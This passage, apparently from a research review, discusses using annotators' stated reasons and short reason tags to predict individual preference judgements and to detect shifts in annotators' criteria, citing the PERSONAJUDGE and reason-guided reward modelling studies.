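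Stated reasons can reveal differences that repeated comparisons miss. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the project meant something else. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who later watched replays of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers then gave language models examples of one person's judgements and used the models to predict the person's other choices. The examples improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a model with no examples. Explanations helped most, while records of how people had used the interface often made predictions worse. The explanations must therefore contain some information about how people choose, even if people sometimes misremember their reasons.

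Short tags take less effort than spoken explanations. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 350 pairs of robot routes and marked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A reward model learned to predict both the choices and the tags. Adding its scores to the robot's ordinary reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%, but the preference labels alone could have produced that gain. In a study of stability, tags would be most useful on hidden repeats. If an annotator reverses a choice and changes the reason from "more accurate" to "more concise", that is some evidence that their criterion changed.
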